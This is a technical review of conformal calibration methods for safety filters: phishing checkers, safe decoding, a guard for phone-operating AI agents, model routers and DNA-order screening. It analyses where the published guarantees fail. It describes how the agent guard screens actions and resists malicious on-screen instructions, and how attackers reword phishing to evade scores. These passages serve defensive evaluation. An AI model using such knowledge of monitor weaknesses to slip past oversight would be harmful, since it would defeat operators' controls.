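The filter uses the p-value to choose between four responses. It delivers an email if p is above 10%, sends it to an analyst if p is between 1% and 10%, passes it to a specialist if p is between 0.5% and 1%, and blocks it if p is 0.5% or below. Each cut-off limits the share of legitimate emails with p-values at or below it, so up to 10% of legitimate emails may be sent to an analyst or specialist, or blocked.

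The guarantee is an average over calibration sets. For scores without ties, a threshold that allows 19 false alarms among 2,000 legitimate emails has a 47% chance of a long-run false-alarm rate above 1%. The high-confidence rule used for the fire alarms also works here, with the order of the scores reversed. At δ = 5%, it would allow 12 false alarms.

A bound on false alarms is more robust to an adversary than a bound on misses. Senders of phishing emails can reword them to score lower, which raises the miss rate but does not change the scores of legitimate emails, so the false-alarm bound still holds. An attacker could undermine that bound only by tampering with the calibration emails or the legitimate traffic.

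### Three models and their false alarms

Bista and colleagues compared the conformal threshold with an ordinary one tuned on a separate validation set. They used 39,935 public emails and tested on 3,911 legitimate and 4,080 unsafe ones, 71% of which were spam. The scores came from BERT, a small language model that they trained for the task, and from Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which they prompted for a probability. All three models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the error rates are a poor guide to what a current model could achieve. The table shows the results for a 1% false-alarm target.

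| Model | Distinct scores | Misses / false alarms, ordinary threshold | Misses / false alarms, conformal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.4% / 0.8% | 0.5% / 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 6.2% / 4.0% | 12.5% / 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 11.3% / 1.5% | 43.6% / 0.1% |

The conformal threshold met the target for all three models, while the ordinary threshold met it only for BERT. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression, two standard ways of adjusting scores to match observed frequencies, gave exactly the same results as the ordinary threshold for Claude and GPT-4o. Neither method can separate emails that have the same score.

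Sampling error cannot explain Claude's fourfold overshoot if the validation and test emails are alike. A threshold with a true false-alarm rate of 4% would flag about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails, while a 1% target allows 17. The tuned threshold may have fallen on a score shared by many emails, all of which the filter then flagged. If so, a more careful count on the validation set would have removed most of the overshoot, and the comparison makes conformal calibration look better than it should.

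With BERT, if 2% of emails are unsafe, the conformal threshold reduces false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails, with almost the same miss rate. These figures count only emails with p at or below 1%. Under the four-response scheme, BERT's measured false-alarm rate at the 10% cut-off was 9.7%, so about 950 legitimate emails in every 10,000 emails would go to an analyst or receive a stricter response.

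### Tied scores

GPT-4o's recall, the share of unsafe emails it flagged, fell from 88.7% to 56.4% under the conformal threshold because the model produced only ten distinct scores, which left few places to put a threshold. At one threshold, it flagged 56.4% of unsafe emails and 0.1% of legitimate ones. At the next threshold that Bista and colleagues report, it flagged 88.7% of unsafe emails and 1.5% of legitimate ones. The emails in between appear to share a score, so the filter has to flag all of them or none. Flagging them would exceed the 1% target for legitimate emails, so the conformal threshold leaves them unflagged.

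The bound remains valid because the p-value counts ties against the new email. But changing the target often has no effect. GPT-4o's results were identical at every target tested from 0.1% to 1%, and raising the target to 5% gave a false-alarm rate of only 1.5%.

Averaging several runs creates more distinct scores. Bista and colleagues ran GPT-4o again with some randomness in its output. A single run gave 33 distinct scores and a recall of 28.5%. The mean of three runs gave 105 distinct scores and a recall of 73.2%, with the false-alarm rate unchanged at 0.5%. They attribute the higher recall to the finer scale of scores, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the single random run had more distinct scores than the original deterministic run and only half its recall. Averaging also reduces the noise in each score, which probably improves the ranking. This method requires three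 model calls per email, and the operator has to fix the number of runs before calibration.

Breaking ties at random uses fewer resources. It raised GPT-4o's recall to 80.0% at a false-alarm rate of 1.1%, which is consistent with a true rate of 1%. However, 17% of decisions depended on a random number, and using a second set of random numbers changed the decision on 7% of emails. Analysts would find it hard to explain why the filter blocked one email and delivered an identical one. A sender could also exploit the randomness by sending the same message repeatedly, unless the filter always used the same random number for the same text.

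### Where a false-alarm guarantee falls short

The false-alarm bound depends on legitimate email staying the same as in the calibration data. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from the Enron company and tested it on those from the SpamAssassin collection, the false-alarm rate was 2.1%, about twice the target. With the two collections swapped, GPT-4o's rate was 1.7%. Claude's rate stayed within the target in both directions. A company that calibrates on internal correspondence and then filters customer email could also exceed its false-alarm target.

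In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) apply the same kind of guarantee to text generation. They train a small classifier to estimate, after each word or word fragment, the probability that the finished response will be safe. If a candidate for the next word or fragment would bring this probability below a threshold, the system rejects it and draws another. They count a false alarm when the filter changes a response that would have been safe anyway.

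If the probability estimates were perfect, a formula would give an upper bound on the share of safe responses changed unnecessarily. For a model with a 90% chance of answering each prompt safely, a threshold of 0.3 would change at most 4.8% of safe responses. Real estimates have errors that invalidate the formula, so Einbinder and colleagues used conformal risk control to set the threshold from responses already judged safe. The measured rate of unnecessary changes closely followed the target.

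The calibration places no such bound on the share of unsafe responses, though an operator can measure it. On one dataset, that share fell from 16% to 6.5% at a setting that allowed the filter to change up to 45% of safe responses. A stricter limit on changes to safe responses would generally leave more unsafe responses in place.

### Two limits on one threshold

An operator with labelled examples of both classes can bound both error rates using a single score. The unsafe examples are used to find the highest threshold that keeps the miss rate within its limit, and the safe examples to find the lowest threshold that keeps the false alarm rate within its limit. If each calculation has a failure probability of δ/2, both bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

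Suppose a company has 200 phishing emails and 2,000 legitimate ones. It wants to miss at most 5% of phishing emails and flag at most 1% of legitimate ones. It also wants 90% confidence that both limits hold, so it allows each calculation a 5% chance of failure. The rule used for the fire alarms allows four misses among the 200 phishing emails, so the threshold can be no higher than the fifth-lowest phishing score. The same rule, reversed for legitimate emails, allows 12 false alarms among the 2,000, so the threshold must be above the thirteenth-highest legitimate score.

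If the fifth-lowest phishing score is 0.62 and the thirteenth-highest legitimate score is 0.48, any threshold above 0.48 and up to 0.62 meets both limits. The company can reuse the same data to choose a threshold within this range, because lowering the threshold from 0.62 cannot add misses and raising it from just above 0.48 cannot add false alarms.

A weaker checker might give 0.31 and 0.74 instead. Controlling misses would then require a threshold of at most 0.31, and controlling false alarms would require one above 0.74, so the data support no single threshold for both. The company can still use both values by delivering emails that score below 0.31, blocking those that score above 0.74 and sending the rest to a person. With 90% confidence, the filter would deliver at most 5% of phishing emails without review and block at most 1% of legitimate ones without review.

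The guarantee does not bound how many emails reviewers must read or how many mistakes they make. If 2% of all email is phishing, and 30% of phishing emails and 12% of legitimate ones fall in the middle, reviewers see 60 phishing emails and 1,176 legitimate ones in every 10,000 emails. Their mistakes add to the filter's. If they let through a tenth of the phishing emails they see, they add 3 percentage points to the total miss rate, which could then reach 8%.

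A suitable threshold may exist even when the limits cross, because both limits include a margin for sampling error. With 2,000 phishing emails instead of 200, the company could allow 83 misses, or 4.2% of the sample instead of 2%, which would raise the upper limit. For Claude Sonnet 4, though, the problem was how the model ranked the emails. None of the thresholds that Bista and colleagues report kept both error rates within their limits on the test emails. The threshold with 0.8% false alarms missed 12.5% of unsafe emails, and the one with 3.0% misses had 6.0% false alarms. If 2% of emails were unsafe, reviewing those between the two thresholds would mean checking about 530 of every 10,000 emails, 19 of them unsafe.

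### How Learn then Test works

The two-limit method relies on misses rising and false alarms falling as the threshold goes up. The settings cannot be ordered this way if the company also wants to compare two checkers, several prompts or different numbers of averaged runs. Learn then Test (LTT) handles such cases by testing each combination of settings separately.

The user first lists the settings to consider, without looking at the calibration data. Each setting can combine several choices, such as a checker and a threshold. The user also sets a limit on each error rate.

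For each setting, LTT then tests the null hypothesis that at least one of the setting's error rates exceeds its limit. It treats the setting as unacceptable until the data provide enough evidence against this hypothesis. A p-value measures that evidence and must be valid, meaning that if the hypothesis is true, the probability of a p-value of u or less is at most u, for any u between 0 and 1.

For a yes-or-no error such as a miss, the p-value is the same binomial probability that the umbrella algorithm uses. If a setting misses c of n unsafe cases and the limit is α, then

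p = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ c),

where Bin(n, α) is the number of misses among n independent cases when each has probability α.

Graded losses, such as the unmarked share of a polyp, need a different formula. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value, which is the smaller of

exp(−n h(r, α)) and e × P(Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈nr⌉).

Here r is the average loss on the calibration set, the brackets mean rounding up, e is about 2.718, and h(r, α) = r ln(r/α) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − α)). If r is above α, the first expression equals 1. For an average loss of 2% on 200 cases and a 5% limit, the formula gives a p-value of 7.2%. The simpler Hoeffding p-value, exp(−2n(α − r)²), is 70%, which is almost no evidence.

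When a setting has several error rates, LTT computes a p-value for each and uses the largest, without dividing δ among them. If the setting is unacceptable, at least one error rate exceeds its limit, and the p-value for that rate is δ or less with probability at most δ. The largest p-value can't be lower than that one, so it is also valid.

### Correcting for many settings

If LTT certified every setting with a p-value of at most δ, the chance of certifying an unacceptable one would grow with the number of settings. For 50 independent tests of unacceptable settings at a 1% level, that chance could reach 39%. LTT therefore needs a testing procedure that keeps the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false certification, at or below δ.

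The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of settings, N, and certifies those with a p-value of at most δ/N. Each unacceptable setting then passes with probability at most δ/N, and there are at most N of them, so the probability that any of them passes is at most δ. This bound holds however the tests depend on each other, which matters because all the settings use the same calibration cases. When N is large, the cutoff δ/N is very strict.

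Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ among the settings. The user orders the settings before seeing the calibration data, ideally with the most promising first, then tests each in turn at the full level δ and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify an unacceptable setting only if the first unacceptable one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. This guarantee holds for any order fixed in advance, but a poor order can end the search before it reaches a good setting. For a single alarm threshold tested from strictest to loosest, the procedure gives essentially the same answer as the umbrella algorithm, apart from differences due to the spacing of the candidates.

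Graphical testing is a compromise between the two. The user divides δ among the settings and draws arrows between them. When a setting passes, its share of δ moves along the arrows to settings that have not yet passed, which makes them easier to certify. Fixed-sequence testing is the special case in which the first setting starts with all of δ and each setting's arrow leads to the next setting.

### Two checkers and two thresholds

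The company now compares checkers A and B, each with a low and a high threshold, on its 200 phishing emails and 2,000 legitimate ones. The limits are again 5% for misses and 1% for false alarms, with δ at 10%.

| Setting | Misses among 200 (p-value) | False alarms among 2,000 (p-value) | Largest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, low threshold | 1 (0.04%) | 18 (38%) | 38% |
| A, high threshold | 4 (2.6%) | 9 (0.5%) | 2.6% |
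| B, low threshold | 2 (0.2%) | 11 (2.1%) | 2.1% |
| B, high threshold | 6 (12.4%) | 5 (0.007%) | 12.4% |

All four settings are within both limits on the sample, but Bonferroni certifies only B with the low threshold because it requires a p-value of at most 2.5%. A with the high threshold narrowly fails.

Suppose earlier data led the company to fix the testing order as B low, A high, B high, A low. Fixed-sequence testing at the 10% level certifies the first two settings and stops at the third. If the company had put A low first, testing would have stopped there and certified no settings.

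For a graphical test, the company could start with 5% on B low and 5% on A high, and move each share to the same checker's other threshold if the first one passes. Both starting settings pass, so B high and A low are then tested at 5% each, and both fail. The result is the same as with the better fixed order, but it doesn't depend on a single sequence, because B low could still have passed if A high had failed.

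### Choosing a setting and empty results

The company can use the same 2,200 emails to choose between its two certified settings. It might prefer A for its fewer false alarms or B for its fewer misses. Because of the correction, there is at least a 90% chance that every certified setting meets both limits, in which case either choice is acceptable, however the company makes it. The company would not have this guarantee if it skipped the tests and chose among all four settings by sample error alone.

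Other settings may be better than the two certified ones. B with the high threshold missed only 3% of the 200 phishing emails in the sample, so its true miss rate may well be below 5%, but 200 emails are too few to show this at the required confidence level. The true error rates of the certified settings may also be higher than their observed rates.

Sometimes no setting passes, so LTT gives the operator no guaranteed setting to deploy. This can happen because the checkers are too weak, there are too few calibration cases, or the correction is too strict for the length of the list. Angelopoulos and colleagues simulated 1,000 settings, some of which truly met a 10% limit. Even with 5,000 calibration cases, neither Bonferroni nor fixed-sequence testing certified any of them. When no setting passes, the operator can block everything, send cases to people or gather new data. Loosening the limits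 until something passes on the old data would be another search, which the original correction does not cover.

### Experiments with several limits

In their largest demonstration, Angelopoulos and colleagues limited three error rates of a program that finds objects in photographs. The program's three settings mainly controlled how many objects it reported, how large it drew their outlines and how many possible names it gave each one. Changing any of them could affect all three error rates, so tuning the settings one at a time would not have been enough.

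The first limit required the program to find and correctly name at least half of the objects in an image, on average. The second required an average overlap of at least 50% between the reported and true outlines, measured as the area they share divided by the area covered by either. The third set how often the list of names for a reported object had to include the right one. The target was probably 75% of reported objects, though the paper gives this limit as 0.25 in its captions and 0.75 in its text. Reported objects that did not exist counted against the program on the second and third measures.

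The grid had 50 × 5 × 25 = 6,250 settings, so at δ = 10%, Bonferroni tested each one at a level of 0.0016%. The researchers calibrated on 3,000 images, tested on 2,000, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. Both Bonferroni and a fixed-sequence method kept all three error rates within their limits. The naming error was close to its limit and the other two were well within theirs, because the researchers chose among certified settings by looking first for the shortest lists of names and only then for more objects and better outlines.

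A second experiment is closer to a filter that can make two kinds of error. The program had to reject unfamiliar images while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of familiar ones. It also had to give a list of possible labels for each image it accepted, and the list could omit the correct label for at most 1% of those images. With 8,000 calibration images and δ at 10%, graphical testing broke a limit in 10% of trials, which was all the risk allowed. The program also rejected over 99% of images from a different collection, but this figure is only a measurement, because no limit applied to how many unfamiliar images it accepted.

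The same experiment shows that the grid of thresholds has to match the range of the scores. The unfamiliarity score ranged only from 0.890 to 0.899, so only nine of 1,000 evenly spaced thresholds fell within its range. Angelopoulos and colleagues had to rescale the score by hand. They note that training data could be used to choose the rescaling, which would leave the calibration set untouched.

### Searching large grids

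Testing thousands of settings wastes statistical power on many that nobody would want to use. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by splitting the calibration data in two. It uses the first part to discard any setting that another beats on every measure, and to order the rest by their estimated p-values. Fixed-sequence testing on the second part then starts with the most promising setting. The guarantee holds because the second part is not used to choose the order, but splitting the data leaves fewer cases for the tests.

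The experiments used a version of BERT that saves computation by skipping parts of its work. The goal was to choose, from a grid of 6,480 settings, one that minimised computation while keeping the loss of accuracy within a limit. On all five text-classification tasks, Pareto Testing found settings that needed less computation than those found by earlier LTT methods. The paper compares violations on one task, where the two methods without a correction for the search broke the accuracy limit more often than the allowed 10%. An operator of a phishing filter could use the same approach to limit both misses and false alarms while minimising the number of model calls.

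Calibrating for only one limit can lead to frequent violations of the other. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, tested a wireless network scheduler that had to limit delays for two classes of users. When LTT controlled only the first class's delay, the second class's delay exceeded its limit in 83% of runs. When LTT controlled only the second class's delay, the first class's delay exceeded its limit in 87% of runs. Pareto Testing with both limits controlled both delays.

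Some newer methods certify more settings but give a weaker guarantee. Farzaneh and Simeone describe one that arranges candidates in a graph by how reliable the user expects them to be. In a test on 100 prompts for classifying film reviews, it found shorter acceptable prompts than LTT or Pareto Testing. But it controls only the false discovery rate, the expected share of unacceptable settings among those certified. A 10% rate is consistent with one bad prompt in a certified set of ten, and it doesn't protect a user who picks the shortest prompt if that is the bad one. For a single deployed filter, the family-wise error rate is the relevant one.

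Adaptive LTT keeps that stronger guarantee and saves labels by letting the user check the results as they arrive. Ordinary p-values don't allow this, because repeated checking gives an unacceptable setting many chances to look good. Adaptive LTT instead keeps a running total for each setting, which starts at 1 and is multiplied after each labelled case by

1 + μ(α − loss),

where μ is a positive number below 1/(1 − α) that sets the size of the bet. If the true error rate is above α, this factor averages less than 1, so the total tends to shrink. The chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, however often the user looks.

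For a 5% limit on misses, a μ of 1 multiplies the total by 1.05 for each unsafe email caught and by 0.05 for each one missed. A setting that catches every unsafe email reaches the total of 10 needed for 90% confidence after 48 unsafe emails, compared with 45 for a fixed-size test. Each miss takes about 61 more catches to offset. With μ at 0.5, a setting with no misses needs 94 unsafe emails, but each miss takes only about 26 catches to offset. The user can change μ during the test, provided that each value depends only on earlier cases.

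With several settings, the Bonferroni correction requires the total to reach N/δ, which is 40 for the company's four settings. The user can also spend new labels on the settings that look best so far and stop once enough of them pass. This matters most when each test takes a lot of time or computation, such as a robot attempting a task or a long run of a language model. For a phishing filter, each labelled email can test every setting at once, so most of the saving in labels would come from stopping early.

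## Phone agents and model routers that bound a different rate

Two kinds of AI system from 2026 bound rates that depend on how common unsafe cases are, although their guarantees sound like bounds on the miss rate. A guard for phone-operating agents bounds P(unsafe and passed), the share of all actions that are both harmful and executed. Model routers, which send a query to a cheaper model when that seems safe, bound P(unsafe given passed), the share of passed queries that were unsafe to pass.

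### A guard for phone agents

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard for agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. Before each action, a model called the Guardian gives the proposed action a suspicion score based on the action itself, the screen, the user's goal and the recent history. Actions below the threshold run immediately. The rest go to a second model, the Diagnostician, which can stop the task, ask the user to confirm or tell the agent to reconsider. Both models treat on-screen text as evidence rather than instructions, so that a malicious pop-up can't replace the user's goal.

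The loss is 1 if an action is harmful and runs, and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold lets more actions run, so the loss can only rise with it, and conformal risk control applies. The rule picks the highest t for which

(number of harmful calibration actions that score below t + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where n counts all calibration actions, harmful or not. With 1,075 actions and a 5% budget, up to 52 harmful ones may score below the threshold. If the whole set contains 52 or fewer, or about 4.8%, the rule lets every action run.

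Feng and colleagues say a 1% budget means that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average. That would require a bound on P(unsafe given passed), which the formula does not give. A guard that let only half of all proposed actions run could meet a 5% budget even if 10% of the executed actions were harmful. The budget also applies to each action rather than each task. The reported running times imply about five actions per task, so a 5% budget permits an average of one harmful action in every four tasks. Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARB*, instead bound the total harm over a whole task.

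### The miss rate behind a 2.4% harm rate

The calibrated threshold was 0.952. Of 1,075 actions, 90% ran, including 26 harmful ones (2.42% of all actions). Unless many scores tie, the rule should raise the threshold until about 52 harmful actions run. Feng and colleagues do not explain why only 26 did.

The paper doesn't report the Guardian's miss rate here, but its other tests narrow it down. In one variant, 95 harmful actions ran, so the set contains at least 95 harmful actions. It can contain at most 134, because the Guardian passed 26 harmful actions and flagged 108 actions in total. If all the tests used the same actions, the Guardian missed between 19% and 27% of the harmful ones. This fits the result on MobileRisk, a public benchmark for phone agents, where CORA missed 24% of unsafe cases and raised false alarms on 54% of safe ones.

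A fixed threshold of 0.5 also met the 5% budget and let only six harmful actions execute. It flagged 45 more actions than the calibrated threshold, and 20 of those were harmful. Many users would probably accept 25 extra false alarms to stop 20 harmful actions, but a 5% budget gives the operator no reason to.

The bound also seems to leave out the Diagnostician. In a test of that component at the same threshold, executed harm was 5.67%, over the budget. 36 more actions ran than with the Guardian alone, and the number of harmful ones rose by 35. The most likely explanation is that the Diagnostician released some flagged actions, which the calibration formula had counted as blocked.

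### Phone-Harm and the unguarded agents

Feng and colleagues also wrote a separate test set of 300 tasks, Phone-Harm. Half of the tasks, called Harm-150, involve a harmful request, a malicious on-screen message or a likely mistake by the agent. The other 150 are harmless. None of the tasks share templates or prompts with the calibration data, which makes Phone-Harm a useful test of new situations. The lack of overlap also makes exchangeability doubtful, so the 5% bound does not formally apply.

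The table shows results on Harm-150. AutoGLM and UI-TARS are phone agents with public weights. The paper's tables list the other two agents as GPT-5 and Gemini-3, but its appendix identifies them as the smaller GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

| System | Harm rate | "Goal achievement" | "Over-intervention" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, no guard | 0.40% | 37.5% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no guard | 0.84% | 43.3% | 7.7% |
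| AutoGLM, no guard | 3.58% | 44.4% | 1.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5, no guard | 5.73% | 54.5% | 7.7% |
| AutoGLM with keyword rules | 24.37% | 47.5% | 46.2% |
| CORA | 4.37% | 79.8% | 19.2% |

CORA kept the harm rate within the 5% budget, but so did three of the four unguarded agents. The harm rate is the number of harmful executed steps divided by all steps, so it depends heavily on how many harmful steps an agent proposes. Feng and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 mini had a low rate because it was very cautious or stopped early. Meeting the budget is not evidence that a guard works if the agent already meets it alone. To show that the guard works, the researchers would need to give it a fixed list of proposed actions and report the share of harmful ones it stops.

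Some results in the table are also hard to explain. AutoGLM's harm rate was almost seven times as high with keyword rules as without them, even though a guard that only blocks actions cannot increase harm on a fixed list of proposals. Feng and colleagues say the rules failed to generalise, but that would not raise the harm rate. The guarded and unguarded agents may have followed different paths through the tasks. The harm rates of UI-TARS and of every version of AutoGLM are whole multiples of 1/279, so the tests probably covered only 279 steps. If so, unguarded AutoGLM executed ten harmful steps, and CORA's rate corresponds to about twelve, a difference well within sampling error.

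The appendix defines "goal achievement" as the share of steps that run, not the share of tasks completed, but by that definition an unguarded agent would score 100%. The paper also reports the harmful share of executed steps. This share cannot be lower than the harm rate, because it has the same numerator and a denominator that is no larger, yet the reported share is lower for GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and the keyword rules. At least some of the figures therefore do not follow the published definitions.

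"Over-intervention" is the share of steps sent to the Diagnostician, whether or not they were harmful. CORA's rate was 19.2% on Harm-150 but 0.4% on the harmless tasks, which suggests that the guard rarely interrupts ordinary use. On 20 ordinary tasks from another benchmark, AndroidWorld, AutoGLM completed six alone and eight with CORA. Twenty tasks are too few to show an improvement, but there is no sign that the guard hindered the agent.

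When Feng and colleagues combined the harmful and harmless tasks with equal weight, CORA's harm rate fell from 4.37% to 2.19% and AutoGLM's from 3.58% to 1.79%. The rates fell because the harmless tasks added steps without adding harm, not because either system had become safer.

### Routers and the unsafe share of passed cases

*Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) studies a choice between a random forest of 1,500 decision trees, which is accurate but opaque, and a single decision tree, which takes less computation and is easier to understand. A simple classifier, called the gate, evaluates each input before either model runs. Passing an input means sending it to the single tree. An input is unsafe to pass if the single tree's error would exceed the forest's by more than a set tolerance.

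Their target limits P(unsafe given passed). If π is the prevalence of unsafe inputs, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, this equals

πm / (πm + (1 − π)(1 − f)).

As the threshold rises, m goes up and f goes down, so the numerator and denominator both grow and the ratio can rise or fall. Suppose a gate ranks 30 queries from least to most suspicious, and the 1st, 11th and 12th are unsafe. If the gate passes only the first query, the unsafe share of passed queries is 100%. It is 10% if the gate passes ten, 25% if it passes 12, and 10% again if it passes all 30. The share of all 30 queries that are both unsafe and passed never falls, going from 1/30 to 3/30. Balaji points out that because the unsafe share of accepted cases can both rise and fall, conformal risk control does not apply directly to it.

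The formula also shows when routing is impossible. To keep the unsafe share at or below α, a threshold must satisfy

(1 − f)/m ≥ π(1 − α) / ((1 − π)α).

Meeting the 20% target when 84% of inputs are unsafe would require safe inputs to pass 21 times as often as unsafe ones. No threshold in the experiments came close to that ratio, and the router sent nothing to the single tree.

### Searching until something passes

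Uddin and colleagues calculate a 90% Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the unsafe share at each threshold. They start with the most lenient threshold, which passes every input, and tighten it until the upper limit is no higher than the target. They argue that this is fixed-sequence testing and needs no correction for the number of thresholds tried.

Fixed-sequence testing stops at the first failure, but this search continues past failures until it finds a success. Suppose the gate's scores are pure noise and slightly more than 20% of inputs are unsafe, so every threshold breaks a 20% target. Any one threshold fixed in advance has at most a 10% chance of passing the test. With 38 calibration cases, the chance that at least one threshold passes is about 21%, and it grows with more cases. The stated 90% confidence therefore does not hold in general.

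*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) searches in the valid direction. It starts with the strictest threshold, loosens it until one fails, and keeps the last threshold that passed. The proof does not require the unsafe share to be monotone. Very strict thresholds accept too few cases to certify anything, so Kotte considers only those that accept at least 20 calibration cases. Balaji similarly starts at the smallest number of accepted cases that could meet the target. With a target of three-quarters of each language model's own error rate, this method accepted 16% of answers on average, compared with 5% under a Bonferroni correction.

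Another option is to rely on test results and state that there is no finite-sample guarantee, as *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) does for a similar uncorrected search over Clopper–Pearson limits.

### How often the routers broke their targets

Uddin and colleagues tested their router on 35 datasets at six tolerances, with about 300 calibration cases each. The table shows how often the unsafe share of passed test inputs exceeded the target. It counts only the combinations of dataset and tolerance in which the router passed at least one input.

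| Target | Combinations with routing | Target exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34 | 21% |
| 20% | 66 | 12% |
| 30% | 82 | 7% |

At a 5% target the figure was 36%. These results are not enough to tell whether the missing correction matters in practice. "Route nothing" counts as a success in the stated 10% failure rate, and only seven of the 210 combinations exceeded the 10% target. Small test sets also make some acceptable thresholds look bad. On 22 other datasets with more varied subjects, the router exceeded the 10% target in none of 35 cases and the 20% target in one of 38.

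At the 20% target, the router sent 66% of inputs to the single tree under the loosest tolerance. Only 18% of inputs were unsafe at that tolerance, so sending all of them would also have met the target on average. Under a stricter tolerance, 34% were unsafe and the router sent 24% to the tree. Kotte proves that when the prevalence π of unsafe cases exceeds the target α, any system must hold back at least (π − α)/(1 − α) of its cases. Here that minimum is about 18%, so a perfect gate could have sent roughly 82% to the tree. Most of the gap between 24% and 82% arose because the gate ranked inputs little better than chance.

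The same selection problem arises when an operator compares routing policies for language models. In *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) set a maximum error rate on answered queries and a minimum share of queries answered. They chose the cheapest policy that met both limits on an audit sample. In 32% of deployments, the chosen policy broke at least one limit on new queries. The more common failure was answering too few queries, so the 32% is not a rate of unsafe routing.

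Learn then Test with Holm's correction, a slightly less strict version of Bonferroni, reduced this to 0.12%, but the operator could deploy a router in only 78% of cases instead of 92%. Pareto Testing deployed in 84% of cases and failed in 0.6% of them. Requiring the audit results to beat both limits by ten percentage points worked well for a rule with no proven guarantee, deploying in 86% of cases and failing in 1.8% of them.

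A correction lets fewer cases pass when the target is strict and data are scarce. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, simulated checkers calibrated on 200 cases with a 5% target. Choosing the loosest threshold that met the target on the sample led to violations in 49% to 73% of trials. Clopper–Pearson limits with a Bonferroni correction led to no violations, but passed less than 1% of cases.

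### Converting between the rates

Suppose a checker misses 20% of unsafe cases, roughly as CORA's Guardian does, and raises false alarms on 5% of safe ones. The second and third columns show how the other two rates change with prevalence. The last two columns show the highest miss rate that would keep each of those rates within 5%, with false alarms still at 5%.

| Prevalence | P(unsafe and passed) | P(unsafe given passed) | Miss rate permitted by a 5% limit on P(unsafe and passed) | Miss rate permitted by a 5% limit on P(unsafe given passed) |
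|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 100% | 95% |
| 20% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 10.0% | 17.4% | 10% | 5% |

A checker that flags one case in 20 at random meets both limits at 5% prevalence, while the checker in the example breaks both at 50% prevalence, although it is far better than random. An operator who states either rate should therefore also state the prevalence in the calibration data and the result of passing every case.

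Bounding P(unsafe and passed) suits an operator with a fixed allowance for total harm and a stable mix of cases. At 1% prevalence, the system would execute about 200 harmful actions out of 100,000 proposed, and the operator can compare that number with the cost of compensation or repair. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, recommend such a bound for a fixed risk budget. They warn that a system can meet it by passing only a few cases, even if those few are fairly risky.

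Bounding P(unsafe given passed) suits people who rely on each passed case without checking it, such as router users who receive the cheaper model's answer. Bai and Jin recommend bounding this rate when a system should pass only low-risk cases.

Of the three rates, only the miss rate does not depend on how common unsafe cases are, so it is the best for judging a checker and for any setting where attackers control how common those cases are. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets separate thresholds for different fields of an agent's tool calls, such as the recipient of a payment. It includes a bound among attacked cases for this reason.

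## DNA-synthesis screening with few known hazards

Companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with lists of known pathogens and toxins, and send close matches to a human reviewer. They need a bound on the miss rate itself, because hazardous orders are so rare that passing every order could satisfy a limit on either of the rates that phone agents and model routers bound. Few labelled hazards exist, and one miss could be serious enough to justify a target far below 5%. *CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) used conformal risk control to calibrate a screening system, and tested it on kinds of hazard absent from its training and calibration data.

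### Three signals and ten left-out families

Hasan drew 200 toxins and 400 harmless proteins from UniProt, a public protein database, and computed three signals for each. The similarity signal measures how many short stretches of sequence the protein shares with its closest match among known toxins. The panel signal is the average of the middle three hazard ratings from five language models, each given the database's description of the protein. The text signal measures how closely that description resembles descriptions of known toxins. A logistic regression with no negative weights combines the signals into one suspicion score, so a rise in one signal can never lower the score.

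Each of ten tests left out one biological family to imitate a new kind of hazard. Hasan trained the system on 70% of the remaining hazards and used the other 30%, about 55 on average, to set the threshold. Each test then combined the left-out family's hazards, which numbered between 5 and 29, with twice as many harmless records. Some families were less new to the system than others, because four of the ten were subfamilies of snakes, and leaving one out still left its relatives in the training data.

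At a 5% target, the system missed no hazards in any of the ten tests. It raised one false alarm, among the 20 harmless records in one test. It raised none without the similarity signal. Hasan concludes that similarity slightly harms the combined score, but one record is too little evidence for that.

The results probably overstate how well the system would work on real orders. Hasan counted a protein as a hazard if UniProt's curators had tagged it with the keyword "toxin". The language models and the text signal both take each record's keywords as input, and Hasan does not mention removing that tag. If it was still there, the input contained the label the system was meant to predict. A real order comes with a sequence and customer details, and a newly designed protein has no curated description. A customer could also write a misleading description, a problem Hasan leaves to future work.

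### Why a weak score flags everything

With similarity as the only signal, the calibrated threshold flagged every harmless record in all ten tests. At a 5% target with 51 to 58 calibration hazards, the rule allows one miss, so the threshold is the second-lowest hazard score. If two hazards share no stretch of sequence with any known toxin, both get the lowest possible score. The threshold then equals that score, so every order reaches it and is flagged, even if all the other hazards score far above every harmless protein.

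Hasan attributes this failure to the left-out family, but the scores of that family's hazards don't affect the false alarms. The threshold comes from the other families' hazards, and false alarms are counted only among harmless records. A likelier cause is that 62 of the 200 hazards came from groups with fewer than five members in the sample. Many of these probably had no close relative among the training hazards. If so, similarity alone would have flagged nearly everything even with no family left out.

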